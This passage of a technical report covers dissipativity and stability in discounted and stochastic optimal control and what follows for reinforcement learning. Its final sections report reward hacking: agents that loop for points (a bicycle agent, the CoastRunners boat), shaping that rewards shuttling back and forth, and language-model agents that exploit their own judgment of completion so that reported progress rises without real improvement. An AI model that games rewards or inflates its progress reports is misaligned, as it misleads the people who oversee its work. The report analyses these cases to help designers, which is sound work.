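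In the two-state system with γ = 0.334, the closed loop is stable, and the state's distance from 0 shrinks by about 5 per cent a step in the long run. But V rises by 0.0027 in one step from the state (0.109, 0.994), so V alone is not a Lyapunov function. V + λ is one, for a λ that Zanon and Gros found with standard optimisation software.

When γ is below 0.3109, a storage function could always be found for either inequality alone, but the system is unstable. In the doubling system, for example, with λ(x) = cx² and γ = 0.3, the first inequality holds for c between −2.84 and 1.17, and the second for c between −3.15 and −2.84. These ranges meet but do not overlap. At γ = 0.5, the ranges are −3.56 to 0.56 and −3.56 to −2.22, so every c in the second range satisfies both inequalities.

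### Discounting that stops a cycle

In the switching example, x+ = u with stage cost 2xu + (ω − 1)u², discounting works the other way. Near 0, where the limits on the state do not matter, the optimal policy is x+ = −x/D, where D is the larger solution of

D² − (ω − 1)D + γ = 0

A real solution exists only if ω is at least 1 + 2√γ. Above that value, the system is discounted strictly dissipative at 0, with a quadratic storage function. Below it, some path that starts at 0 has a negative discounted total cost, so staying at 0 isn't optimal. The closed loop settles only if D is greater than 1, which requires ω > 2 + γ. This second threshold is higher than the first by (1 − √γ)², which approaches zero only as γ approaches 1.

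At γ = 0.25 the thresholds are 2 and 2.25. With ω = 2.1, the system is therefore discounted strictly dissipative, and if the state starts exactly at 0, staying there is optimal. But D is 0.78, so a small deviation from 0 changes sign and grows by 28 per cent at each step, until the state reaches its limits and alternates between 1 and −1. The pair of inequalities from Zanon and Gros, again with λ(x) = cx², holds exactly when ω exceeds 2 + γ, so it fails here, consistent with the instability.

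With ω = 2.5, the loop settles only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5. Without discounting, the best behaviour is to cycle between 1 and −1, which saves 0.5 per step for ever. At γ = 0.25, the controller instead follows x+ = −0.76x, which gives up that permanent saving for a larger one at the start. Starting from 1, this policy saves 0.65 on the first step and 0.76 in total after discounting, compared with a discounted total of 0.67 for the cycle.

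As γ approaches 0, only the present stage cost counts, and the policy becomes x+ = −x/(ω − 1), the same as that of the two-step controller whose plans must end at 0. Strong discounting thus has the same effect as a short horizon, because the cycle's later savings barely count.

A smaller discount factor is therefore neither safe nor dangerous in general. It removed stability from the doubling system, where staying near 0 takes continued effort for a later benefit. In the switching example, it produced stability but lost the cycle's profit.

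### The resting point moves

Even when the closed loop settles, it may not settle at the steady state with the lowest cost. Grüne and colleagues illustrate this with the system x+ = u and stage cost (x + 1)² + (u − 1)², where x and u lie between −2 and 2. The lowest-cost steady state is x = 0, where the stage cost is 2.

Each state after the first appears in the total twice. The controller first pays (x − 1)² for choosing it as the next state, and one step later it pays γ(x + 1)² for being there. The sum is smallest at

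x = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The optimal policy moves to this state in one step and stays there. At γ = 0.5, the state is 1/3, where each step costs 20/9, compared with 2 at state 0. The discounted cost of staying at 0 forever is 4, and the discounted cost of staying at 1/3 is 4.44. Moving from 0 to 1/3 and staying there costs only 3.67, because the move brings an immediate saving and the higher costs come later. Moving back to 0 and staying there would cost 4.78, more than the 4.44 for staying at 1/3, so the controller does not return.

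The same effect is familiar from the theory of economic growth. In Brock and Mirman's 1972 model, capital x produces an output Ax^a, with a between 0 and 1. A planner divides the output between consumption and next year's capital to maximise the discounted sum of the logarithm of consumption. The optimal policy invests the fraction γa of output, and capital converges to (γaA)^(1/(1−a)). Capital converges for every γ, but a lower γ gives a lower level. With a = 1/3, a planner with γ = 0.95 ends up with 7 per cent less capital than one who does not discount, and a planner with γ = 0.5 ends up with 65 per cent less.

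In Zanon and Gros's framework, the resting point is the steady state that minimises their equivalent undiscounted cost. That cost contains both γ and V, so the resting point generally shifts with γ.

The starting state can matter too. Suppose a plant costs 1 per step to run where it is and nothing to run elsewhere, but moving it costs 3. Staying has a discounted total cost of 1/(1 − γ), so moving lowers the total only if γ is greater than 2/3. Below that, the plant stays wherever it starts. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) treats such cases with a dissipativity condition that holds only near one steady state. Under suitable growth conditions on V, nearby optimal paths remain close to that steady state for discount factors within an interval. The lower end of the interval depends only on conditions near the steady state,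 while the upper end also depends on the problem elsewhere, because giving the future more weight may make it optimal to move to a distant alternative.

### Cycles and chaos in economic growth

Economists studied these questions long before control engineers did. Their turnpike theorems show that planners who discount only a little behave almost like planners who do not discount. Lionel McKenzie proved a neighbourhood version in 1983, in which optimal paths end up in a region around the steady state that shrinks as γ approaches 1. *On optimal growth models when the discount factor is near 1* (Le Van and Morhaim, 2006) shows that the optimal policy changes continuously with γ all the way up to 1, and also proves a global turnpike theorem.

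With stronger discounting, optimal growth can be cyclical, as Benhabib and Nishimura showed in 1979 and 1985. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, then proved by construction that any twice differentiable rule mapping today's capital to tomorrow's is optimal for some growth problem with a small enough discount factor. The paper illustrates the result with a two-sector economy. Some of these rules are chaotic, meaning that the path stays within bounds but never settles or repeats, and tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate.

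One can see how such a problem arises by running the rotation argument backwards. Take the system x+ = u with x and u between 0 and 1. Choose the policy h and the optimal value V first, and define the stage cost as

ℓ(x,u) = (u − h(x))² + V(x) − γV(u)

Adding the discounted future cost γV(u) to the stage cost leaves (u − h(x))² + V(x), which is smallest at u = h(x). The optimal policy is therefore h, for any choice of h.

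The difficulty is to make the cost convex, as standard growth models require, and discounting removes it. Let h(x) = 4x(1 − x), a textbook example of a chaotic rule, and V(x) = x²/(2γ). The stage cost is then

(u − 4x(1 − x))² + x²/(2γ) − u²/2

which is strictly convex for every γ below 1/32. At γ = 0.03, the system is also discounted strictly dissipative at the steady state 0.75, with a linear storage function. Nevertheless, a start at 0.74 leads to 0.770, 0.709, 0.825, 0.578, 0.976 and 0.095.

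Without discounting, a linear system with a strictly convex cost cannot lower its average cost by moving instead of staying at its best steady state. The system in this example would settle at 0, where the stage cost is zero, whereas a typical chaotic path has an average cost of about 6.1 per step. The irregular motion is optimal only because the large cost of a high state, x²/(2γ), is incurred one step later, when discounting gives it almost no weight.

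A discount factor of 0.03 is extreme. At 0.95 a year, a common value in growth models, one planning step would have to last about 68 years to be discounted that heavily. Other constructions need less discounting. Economists have found standard growth models in which an optimal path repeats every three steps at discount factors around 0.36. In systems with one state variable, such a cycle implies chaos. They have also proved that no such path can be optimal above 0.5478, which at 0.95 a year still corresponds to a planning step of almost 12 years.

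## Stability under randomness

So far, this report has treated randomness only as a small disturbance that a controller must withstand. In many problems it is part of the model, because demand, weather or wind changes unpredictably at every step. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a stage cost, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. An equivalent form is x+ = f(x,u,w), where w is noise drawn anew at each step. The controller usually minimises an expected cost, which may be a total, an average or a discounted sum.

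### Why a noisy system never comes to rest

Take the doubling system x+ = 2x + u under the policy u = −1.5x, which halves the state at every step. Now add a random push w of +1 or −1, each with probability one half:

x+ = x/2 + w

The point 0 is asymptotically stable without the pushes, but with them the state leaves 0 at once. No other point is a steady state either, because the two possible pushes always lead to two different next states. No policy can therefore make the system stable in the sense used so far.

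The probability distribution of the state does settle. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. Halving it spreads it evenly between −1 and 1, and the push then moves that interval to −2 to 0 or to 0 to 2. Together these two intervals cover −2 to 2 evenly, so the step leaves the distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called stationary, and here the distribution of the state converges to it from any start. Stability under noise means that a distribution that starts near the stationary one stays near it and converges to it.

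### A distribution that settles while its paths keep switching

A settled distribution can hide a great deal of movement. Let the state be either 1 or −1, and let it switch with probability 0.9 at each step. If p is the probability of being at 1, then

p+ = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p), so p+ − ½ = −0.8(p − ½)

Each step multiplies the probability's deviation from one half by −0.8. If the probability starts at 1, it moves to 0.1, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705, and after twenty steps it is within 0.006 of one half. Yet every path keeps switching in about nine steps out of ten indefinitely.

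Each run alternates almost regularly between the two points, but its phase eventually can't be predicted from where it started. A thousand runs that all start at 1 jump together at first. Each missed switch puts a run out of step with the rest, and eventually about half are at each point at any moment. Distributional stability therefore lets an operator predict how often a limit will be exceeded across many runs, but it doesn't guarantee that any one run will be steady.

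### A constant cost with an unsettled distribution

The expected cost is easy to estimate, but it can be constant even when the state distribution does not converge. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*. Each step reflects the state through the target, so x+ = −x for a target of 0, and the stage cost is x². There is only one action, so the policy is trivially optimal. If the state starts at 1 with probability 0.8 and at −1 with probability 0.2, these probabilities swap at every step and never converge, while the expected cost stays at 1.

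The switching example with ω = 0 behaves in the same way, although there the controller has a choice. Its optimal policy alternates between 1 and −1 at a cost of −3 per step. From a known start, all the probability alternates between the two points. But if the state starts at each point with probability one half, the same policy leaves that distribution unchanged at the same cost, so the cycle is a steady state in terms of distributions.

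This holds more widely because the expected cost and the dynamics are both linear in the joint distribution of state and action. The earlier argument about averaging a cycle of a linear system therefore applies. If the policy may choose actions at random, the average of the distributions along a cycle is stationary and has the same average cost as the cycle. So no cycle of distributions can have a lower average expected cost than the best stationary distribution. It remains uncertain whether the distribution converges to it.

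### Dissipativity for distributions

Once the policy π is chosen, the distribution ρ of the state evolves deterministically as ρ+ = Tρ, where the operator T depends on π. Gros and Zanon used this in *Economic MPC of Markov decision processes* (2022) to extend dissipativity to undiscounted Markov decision processes, treating the distribution as the state.

They replace distance by a dissimilarity measure D(ρ‖ρ′), which is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The storage function λ now takes a distribution as its argument, and strict dissipativity becomes

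λ[Tρ] − λ[ρ] ≤ L[ρ,π] − L₀ − α(D(ρ‖ρ*))

for every distribution and policy. Here L[ρ,π] is the stage cost of the distribution, for instance the expected cost, ρ* is the best stationary distribution, and L₀ is its cost. Gros and Zanon proved that under this condition the optimal infinite-horizon policy makes the state distribution converge to ρ*, as measured by D. The proof rotates the cost as before and uses the rotated optimal value as a Lyapunov function, so that value must also be small near ρ*.

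The definition allows D to be zero for two different distributions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of D. In the switching example with ω = 0, let ρ* put one half on each of 1 and −1, and let λ[ρ] be the expected value of x². The rotated cost is then the expected value of

(x + u)² + 3(1 − u²)

which is at least the expected value of (1 − |x|)². If D compares only the averages of (1 − |x|)², the system is strictly dissipative, and the theorem correctly concludes that the state approaches the pair of points 1 and −1. If D is total variation, strictness fails. A distribution with 0.8 at one point and 0.2 at the other also has a rotated cost of zero when u = −x, although it differs from ρ*. As shown above, that distribution does not converge.

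### Adding a discount factor

Bahari Kordabad and Gros (2022) extend the result to discounted costs in *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory*. They shift the stage cost so that L₀ = 0 and require one storage function λ to satisfy the two inequalities that Zanon and Gros introduced for deterministic systems, with distributions replacing states and D(ρ‖ρ*) replacing the distance from the steady state. The theorem also assumes that λ is bounded and zero at ρ*, that the stage cost is bounded, that the optimal discounted value V stays bounded along the closed loop, and that V + λ is at most some increasing function of D(ρ‖ρ*). Under these conditions, V + λ is a Lyapunov function, and ρ* is asymptotically stable in the sense of D under the discounted optimal policy.

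These conditions are even harder to check than in the deterministic case, since V and λ are now functions on an infinite-dimensional space. Bahari Kordabad and Gros therefore propose learning the storage function. They first show that Zanon and Gros's equivalent undiscounted problem, whose stage cost is here L[ρ,π] − (1 − γ)V[Tρ], remains equivalent with a finite horizon if its terminal cost is V. Since V is unknown, they replace the stage and terminal costs with adjustable functions and fit them with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards.

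For an expected cost, V[ρ] is the average of the ordinary value function over ρ, so ordinary Q-learning on measured states is the natural method. If the fit is exact, the learned terminal cost is nonnegative and the learned stage cost is bounded below by an increasing function of D, then the learned storage function satisfies both inequalities. The paper acknowledges that an exact fit is a strong assumption that may fail in practice, and it contains no numerical example.

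### Predictive control under noise

A predictive controller plans over a finite horizon, so it needs its own analysis. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (Schießl, Selder and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that minimise an expected cost without terminal costs or constraints. Each plan consists of policies rather than fixed inputs, so later inputs can respond to noise that occurs after the plan is made. The proofs treat the state as a random variable, but the paper shows that planning from the measured state gives, with probability one, the same closed loop as planning for all possible states at once. The controller can therefore run without the state's distribution.

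Some work on the stochastic case replaces the steady state with a stationary process, a random path that has the same distribution at every step and is subject to the same noise as the controlled system. One can then compare the two paths in several ways.

| Kind of convergence | What tends to zero | x+ = x/2 + w | Two-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the p-th mean | Average p-th power of the gap between the paths | Yes | No |
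| In probability | Chance that the gap exceeds any given tolerance | Yes | No |
| In distribution | Distance between the two distributions | Yes | Yes |
| In the p-th moment | Difference between the average p-th powers of their sizes | Yes | Yes |

In the halving system, both paths receive the same push, so the gap between them halves at every step. In the two-state chain, two paths that start on opposite sides and switch at the same times always stay on opposite sides, even though their distributions converge. Convergence of moments is weaker still. The chain's state always has size 1, so the moments of that size match from the first step, before the distribution has settled.

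Strict dissipativity is defined separately for each kind, by measuring the margin with the corresponding distance, and the stability theorem then delivers convergence of that kind. It requires four further conditions near the stationary process:

- The storage function is bounded and continuous there, and constant along the process itself.
- The controller can reach the process at an extra cost that stays below a fixed bound for every horizon.
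- The optimal value changes little when the starting state changes little.
- The same holds for the rotated optimal value, uniformly over all horizons.

Under these conditions, the stationary process is a turnpike for optimal plans. If the horizon is long enough, the process is practically asymptotically stable, like the steady state in the deterministic case.

With a similar continuity condition for the infinite-horizon value, Schießl and colleagues also bound the cost. Dissipativity implies that no policy has a lower long-run average cost than the stationary process. The controller's average exceeds that cost by at most ν(N), an error that tends to zero as the horizon N grows. Over K steps, its total cost exceeds that of any control that ends comparably close to the stationary process by at most

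δ₂(N) + Kν(N) + δ₃(K)

where δ₂ and δ₃ also tend to zero. The middle term grows without limit as the system runs. However, so does the total cost itself unless the stationary cost happens to be zero, so the relative loss stays roughly constant.

The numerical example is the system x+ = (u − x)² + w, where w is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.25 with probability 0.3. The stage cost is the expected value of x² + 25u². Control is essential because with u = 0, a state starting at 3 moves to at least 9.25 and then to more than 85. Schießl and colleagues simulated 20,000 paths of 150 steps starting at 3, for horizons of three, four and five steps. With longer horizons, the paths moved closer to the range of the stationary process, and their distribution, mean, variance and average cost moved closer to those of that process.

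The system is a variant of one for which strict dissipativity is proved, but the researchers can no longer guarantee it for the altered cost. They inferred the turnpike from computed plans and estimated the stationary process from the middle of a 15-step plan. The simulation thus shows the predicted behaviour in a case where nobody has verified the theorem's main assumption. The theory also leaves out constraints on the state and assumes that the controller solves every planning problem exactly.

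### Many random processes at once

Dissipativity also helps when a controller manages many similar random processes. In a restless bandit problem, each process, or arm, changes state at random whether or not the controller acts on it, and the controller can act on only a limited share of the arms at a time. An example is a repair crew looking after hundreds of machines that keep wearing out. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of arms, so exact dynamic programming soon becomes impractical.

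Gast and Narasimha, in *Model Predictive Control is Almost Optimal for Restless Bandit* (2025), plan with the fraction of arms in each state. With many arms, these fractions evolve almost deterministically, so the planning problem becomes a linear program. The controller carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. Using dissipativity, they prove that the loss compared with the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N arms, and exponentially in N under a local stability condition. The limiting problem has linear dynamics, linear rewards and convex constraints, so Lagrange multipliers supply the linear storage function needed for dissipativity.

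### Steering towards a chosen distribution

In the work above, the stage cost determines which distribution the system settles at. Shen and colleagues instead let the designer choose a target distribution ρ* and use the dissimilarity D(ρ‖ρ*) as the stage cost. This is tracking with a target distribution in place of a target state. The best action depends on the whole distribution because the cost does, so the policy takes the distribution as input and returns one action that applies to every possible state.

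Their first theorem, for the optimal policy without discounting, assumes that an optimal policy exists wherever the optimal value is finite, that the value stays finite along the closed loop, and that the policy keeps ρ* unchanged. It also requires the stage cost to be bounded below by an increasing function of D(ρ‖ρ*), and the optimal value V to be bounded above by another such function. Under these conditions, ρ* is asymptotically stable in the sense of D. If D is the stage cost, the lower bound holds automatically. The upper bound is harder to satisfy, because the system must be able to approach ρ* at a finite total cost that goes to zero as the initial ρ approaches ρ*.

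One can verify all this in their scalar example,

x+ = a₁x + (1 − a₁)a₂ + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The controller chooses a₁ between 0.70 and 0.95 and a₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. The target is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, and D is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. Only a₁ ≈ 0.78 and a₂ = 1 keep the target unchanged. Applying that action for ever shrinks both errors by at least 22 per cent a step, so the total cost is at most 2.56 times the initial D. This is the required upper bound.

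A normal distribution stays normal in this system, so two numbers describe the state completely. For most nonlinear systems no such finite description is exact. Shen and colleagues nevertheless assume one, with parameters z and target z*, and study how errors weaken the guarantee for a learned policy. Their results have the form

W(z+) ≤ W(z) − σ(|z − z*|) + Δ

W is a Lyapunov function, σ is the certified decrease and Δ combines the errors. For a policy computed from a learned model, Δ is twice the largest error in the learned optimal value, plus the largest change in the true value caused by predicting the wrong next distribution. If the controller must also estimate the present distribution from data, Δ also includes a term for how much that estimate changes the outcome. A version that needs no explicit model replaces the model errors with the error in the estimated decrease of W.

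The inequality guarantees a decrease only where σ(|z − z*|) exceeds Δ. Closer to the target, it guarantees no decrease unless the errors vanish fast enough there. It also applies only to a fixed policy, so it does not cover the training period.

In the scalar example, Shen and colleagues computed these certificates for learned policies. The test for the model-based certificate failed with the smallest data set, which had 100 transitions between distributions. Where certificates held, the region without a guaranteed decrease was much larger than the region in which the learned closed loops settled. The calculation also required the true model, which a designer learning from data does not have.

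### The running robot

The larger experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and common reinforcement-learning test. The usual reward favours speed, but this experiment adds a speed limit. The target distribution is uniform over a band of speeds just below the limit, with the body almost level. The base algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Some versions cap the expected number of steps above the speed limit by adjusting a penalty during training. Others estimate the distribution of total reward, give the policy the recent means and standard deviations of speed and pitch, or reward closeness to the target.

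Shen and colleagues trained each version five times and evaluated each policy on 64 episodes. The table gives results without sensor noise. Distance to the target is the Wasserstein distance for speed. The last column shows how far the speed distribution at individual steps is from its long-run form, so a small number means the distribution has settled.

| Version | Steps above the limit, of 1,000 | Distance to target | Late variation |
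|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 219 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| SAC with cap | 6.8 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Reward-distribution SAC with cap | 11.2 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| The same, with recent speed and pitch data | 2.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Speed and pitch data, target and cap | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Speed and pitch data and target, no cap | 406 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The third and fourth rows give the most informative comparison because these versions differ only in what the policy observes. Information about the recent distribution cut the distance to the target from 1.04 to 0.30, although neither version knew the target. The fifth-row version reduced the distance further, to 0.13, which is less surprising because it was trained to reach the target and the fourth-row version was not. Its evaluation score was also much higher, 11,981 compared with 4,729, partly because the score includes a bonus for closeness to the target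 that was not used in training the fourth-row version. With moderate sensor noise, the distances were 0.14 for the fifth row and 0.21 for the fourth, so knowing the target helped less.

The cap mattered as much as the new objective. Without the cap, feeding back the distribution alone raised the distance from 0.96 to 1.88. Adding the target reduced the distance to 0.81, but only two of the five trained policies stayed within the speed band.

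The robot's policy also differs from the one in the theorems. It uses the latest sensor reading as well as the distribution, which it estimates from a single run. Shen and colleagues did not compute a certificate for this policy, so the only evidence that its speed distribution is stable comes from simulation.

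## What the results imply for reward-driven learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The agent does not need a model of the system, but its problem is still a Markov decision process, and its reward is a stage cost with the sign reversed. Training therefore aims for the same policy that an economic controller approximates by planning.

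### From a Markov decision process to a predictive controller

Reinhardt and colleagues turn a Markov decision process into economic MPC in four steps, each of which simplifies the problem.

1. The planner looks only N steps ahead, and a terminal cost replaces everything later. If this cost equals the optimal value V, the planner loses nothing. Otherwise the best action near the end of the plan may differ from the best action in the same state earlier on.
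2. The planner chooses a fixed sequence of inputs instead of a policy for each later step. The plan then cannot respond to later noise, but the computation need no longer explode as the number of state variables grows.
3. A single predicted path, usually built from the average next state, replaces the random one.
4. The planner drops the discount factor, which matters little if γ is very close to 1.

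For a deterministic system with a correct model, only the finite horizon and the missing discount factor make a difference. With noise, Reinhardt and colleagues prove that the planner still finds the optimal policy if its terminal cost is V and the gap

E[V(x+)] − V(f(x,u))

is the same for every state and input. Here f(x,u) is the next state that the planner predicts, and E denotes the average over the next states that may actually occur. For a linear system with one state variable, a quadratic cost and noise of constant variance σ², V is Px² plus a constant, so the gap is always Pσ². In most other problems it varies. Reinhardt and colleagues expect it to vary little if the problem is smooth and dissipative and the state ends up in a small region. Dissipativity thus has a second use, since it helps to show when a planner with a simple model can stand in for the optimal policy.

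The counterexample is a battery whose charge lies between 0 and 1. Buying a unit of energy costs 2, selling one earns 1, and local supply and demand randomly shift the charge by up to 0.05 per step. The problem is not dissipative. Under the optimal policy, the charge varies over much of its range and repeatedly reaches zero. The predictive controller's policy clearly differs from the optimal one, even though V is almost linear and the gap is therefore close to zero.

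The theorems about optimal infinite-horizon policies apply directly to the policy a learning agent is trying to find, but those about finite-horizon controllers apply only as far as these approximations hold.

### Does a high reward show that behaviour settles?

Bahari Kordabad and Gros warn that an optimal policy does not always stabilise a Markov decision process. Shen and colleagues likewise write that optimising expected return alone does not guarantee a stable state distribution.

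1. A reward is a general economic cost with its sign reversed. Nothing requires it to be highest at a point where the system can rest.
2. Optimal behaviour under such a cost settles only under special conditions, such as strict dissipativity, and with discounting even that may not be enough.
3. Training pushes the agent towards optimal behaviour.
4. A high reward is therefore no evidence, by itself, that the agent's behaviour settles.

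For example, in the doubling system with stage cost u², the policy with the highest reward applies no input and lets the state diverge.

The argument does not show that agents with high rewards are unstable, and each of its premises has exceptions. Some rewards are equivalent to tracking costs, such as a penalty on the distance between a robot's hand and its target. The theory then gives reason to expect the agent to settle, subject to the conditions on the horizon and the discount factor. Whether a reward acts as a tracking cost depends on the dynamics as well as the reward, so a designer has to examine both.

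Trained agents are also not optimal, which can help or harm stability. In the switching example at ω = 2.5, a controller that plans two steps ahead settles because it misses a profitable cycle that a three-step planner finds. Likewise, an agent that settles may stop settling when further training makes it better at earning reward, so tests on a weak agent are poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

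Strict dissipativity limits the harm from errors. Without discounting, let L be the rotated cost and W the optimal value computed with it. Suppose that at every state the agent's action raises the lowest attainable total by at most e, so that L(x,u) + W(x+) ≤ W(x) + e. Since L is at least α(|x − xₛ|),

W(x+) ≤ W(x) − α(|x − xₛ|) + e

This has the same form as the inequality for plans with a free end point, so with the usual bounds on W, the agent ends up near the steady state, and the smaller e is, the closer it gets. In a strictly dissipative problem, near-optimal performance is therefore evidence that the agent settles near the steady state. But the error must be small at every state the agent visits, and an average score over test runs does not establish that.

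Many training tasks end after a fixed number of steps, so the long-run average doesn't affect the training score, but it matters if the agent later runs for much longer. An agent that controls when the task ends can also have an incentive to keep going. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed termination. For example, if hovering near the goal earns 0.1 per step and reaching it earns 1, an agent that hovers for 20 steps before reaching the goal earns 3 in total.

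An observer may also be watching the wrong variables. If a heater keeps a room at exactly 19 °C while its fuel tank empties, the temperature has settled but the state, which includes the fuel level, is still changing. For a learning agent, the state also includes any memory that affects its actions.

In other tasks the designer wants the system to keep changing. A running robot should not come to rest, and a battery that trades energy has to charge and discharge. The designer then needs to know whether the agent settles into the intended pattern. The robot's speed, for example, can converge while its position keeps changing.

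Finally, a stable agent may settle in a harmful or useless state. A cleaning robot that loses reward for every piece of dirt its camera shows could settle with the camera facing a blank wall. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a similar risk for language-model agents that judge their own work. It argues that an agent's judgment that a task is complete is a proxy reward, which the agent can exploit, so its reported progress can rise while nothing outside the agent improves.

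A single loop in an agent's recorded behaviour with a higher average reward than the best steady state proves that the system is not dissipative, even if the agent is not optimal. Finding no such loop proves much less, because the agent may not have discovered one.

### Agents that looped for reward

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early example of an agent collecting reward by going in a loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it earned reward on part of each circle and lost none on the rest.

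Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the problem with four places in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move between places gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last place to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right between places. One move to the right and one back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1 instead of −2, so the agent can accumulate any amount of reward by going back and forth.

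With discounting, the result depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal from the far end is worth about 103, and going back and forth forever is worth about 51. At γ = 0.999, the values are about 106 and 501. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.995, and above that the optimal agent in this example never reaches the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

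A boat at rest hits no targets, so the loop has a higher average reward than any steady state, and the system is therefore not dissipative with respect to a steady state. But the agent's behaviour was regular, since it timed each circle to the targets' return, and the loop may have been a stable cycle. The main fault was that the reward did not measure what the researchers wanted. Stability would not have corrected this, since a boat that came to rest in the lagoon would not have finished the race either.

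*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, as in the boat race, from environments with bugs or missing restrictions. A designer has to revise the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. In a control problem, the reward corresponds to the stage cost, and the environment corresponds to the dynamics and constraints.

Loops still trouble game-playing agents. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, adds three kinds of penalty to stop endless repetition:

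- A small penalty applies once the agent has visited the same tile more than three times in an episode, and a larger one after five visits.
- A detector searches the last 20 actions for repeated patterns, such as alternating between two buttons, and lowers the reward when it keeps finding them.
- Another penalty applies when the agent keeps returning to within a small distance of an earlier position.

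These loops may not have increased the agent's reward, since a poorly trained agent can also repeat itself for no gain. The penalties discourage repetition in either case, but they can also punish an agent that has a good reason to return. *PokeRL* also gives a small bonus for breaking out of a repeated pattern. The bonus must be smaller than the penalties the agent incurred in the pattern, or the agent could gain reward by repeatedly entering and leaving patterns.

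### Why reward shaping cannot create stability

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that preserves the optimal policy. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

γΦ(x+) − Φ(x)

to the reward for moving from x to x+. This is the same operation as rotating the cost. Since the reward is −ℓ(x,u), reversing the sign of the discounted rotated cost L gives

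−L(x,u) = reward + ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) + γλ(x+) − λ(x)

Apart from the constant ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), this is the shaped reward with Φ = λ. A storage function is therefore a potential for which the shaped reward is never higher than at the steady state.

Klassen's proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy uses the value of each action. Let Q(x,u) be the total reward from taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(x,u) − Φ(x). Since Φ(x) is the same for every action in a given state, the best action stays the same.

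In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places still add 3 for each move to the right, but they also subtract 3 for each move to the left. Moving right and back then loses 2, as it did before shaping. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's loop in a similar way, treating the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, however, the targets were the game's own scoring system, not guidance the researchers had added.

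*ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a matching result for agents that carry out long visual tasks. Its rewards depend on a score between 0 and 1 that measures the evidence of progress. Without discounting, a reward for changes in this score sums to zero around every closed loop if and only if it equals h(new) − h(old) for some function h. To see why, let h(x) be the reward for going from 0 to x. The reward for returning from x to 0 must then be −h(x). The rewards for going from 0 to x, then to y and back to 0 must also sum to zero, so the reward for going from x to y is h(y) − h(x).

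By contrast, suppose the agent receives its current score as a reward at every step. It collects 18 if it reaches 0.9 at once and stays there for 20 steps, but only 10.5 if it advances evenly and completes the task at step 20.

With discounting, a single loop can earn a reward even under potential-based shaping. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the theorem guarantees only that all policies starting in the same state receive the same total from shaping. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a grid world with γ = 0.99 that shuttles between two neighbouring cells, taking six steps per round trip. A bonus for approaching the goal, with no deduction for moving away, would be worth up to 2.0 over an endless run. Under potential-based shaping, one round trip earns at most about 0.06, and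 repeating it for ever earns exactly the same shaping total as going to the goal.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an unstable optimal policy stable or destabilise one that settles. In the switching example with ω = 0, moving from 1 to −1 and back earns an undiscounted reward of 6 for any potential, so the optimal agent still cycles. A strict storage function proves that the optimal policy settles, because it shows that the original reward was already equivalent to a tracking reward.

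Shaping can still change what an agent does during training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. If training stops early or several policies are equally good, this guess may affect whether the agent settles.

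Potential-based shaping can also help learning only to a limited extent. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) measures how hard a problem is to learn by the largest expected loss of reward on the way from one state to another. Under mild conditions, shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two.

The best potential for learning is not a strict storage function. Klassen notes that setting the potential Φ equal to the optimal total reward makes the new optimal value zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. In terms of cost, λ = −V, so the rotated cost is zero along every optimal path and lacks the margin that a stability proof needs.

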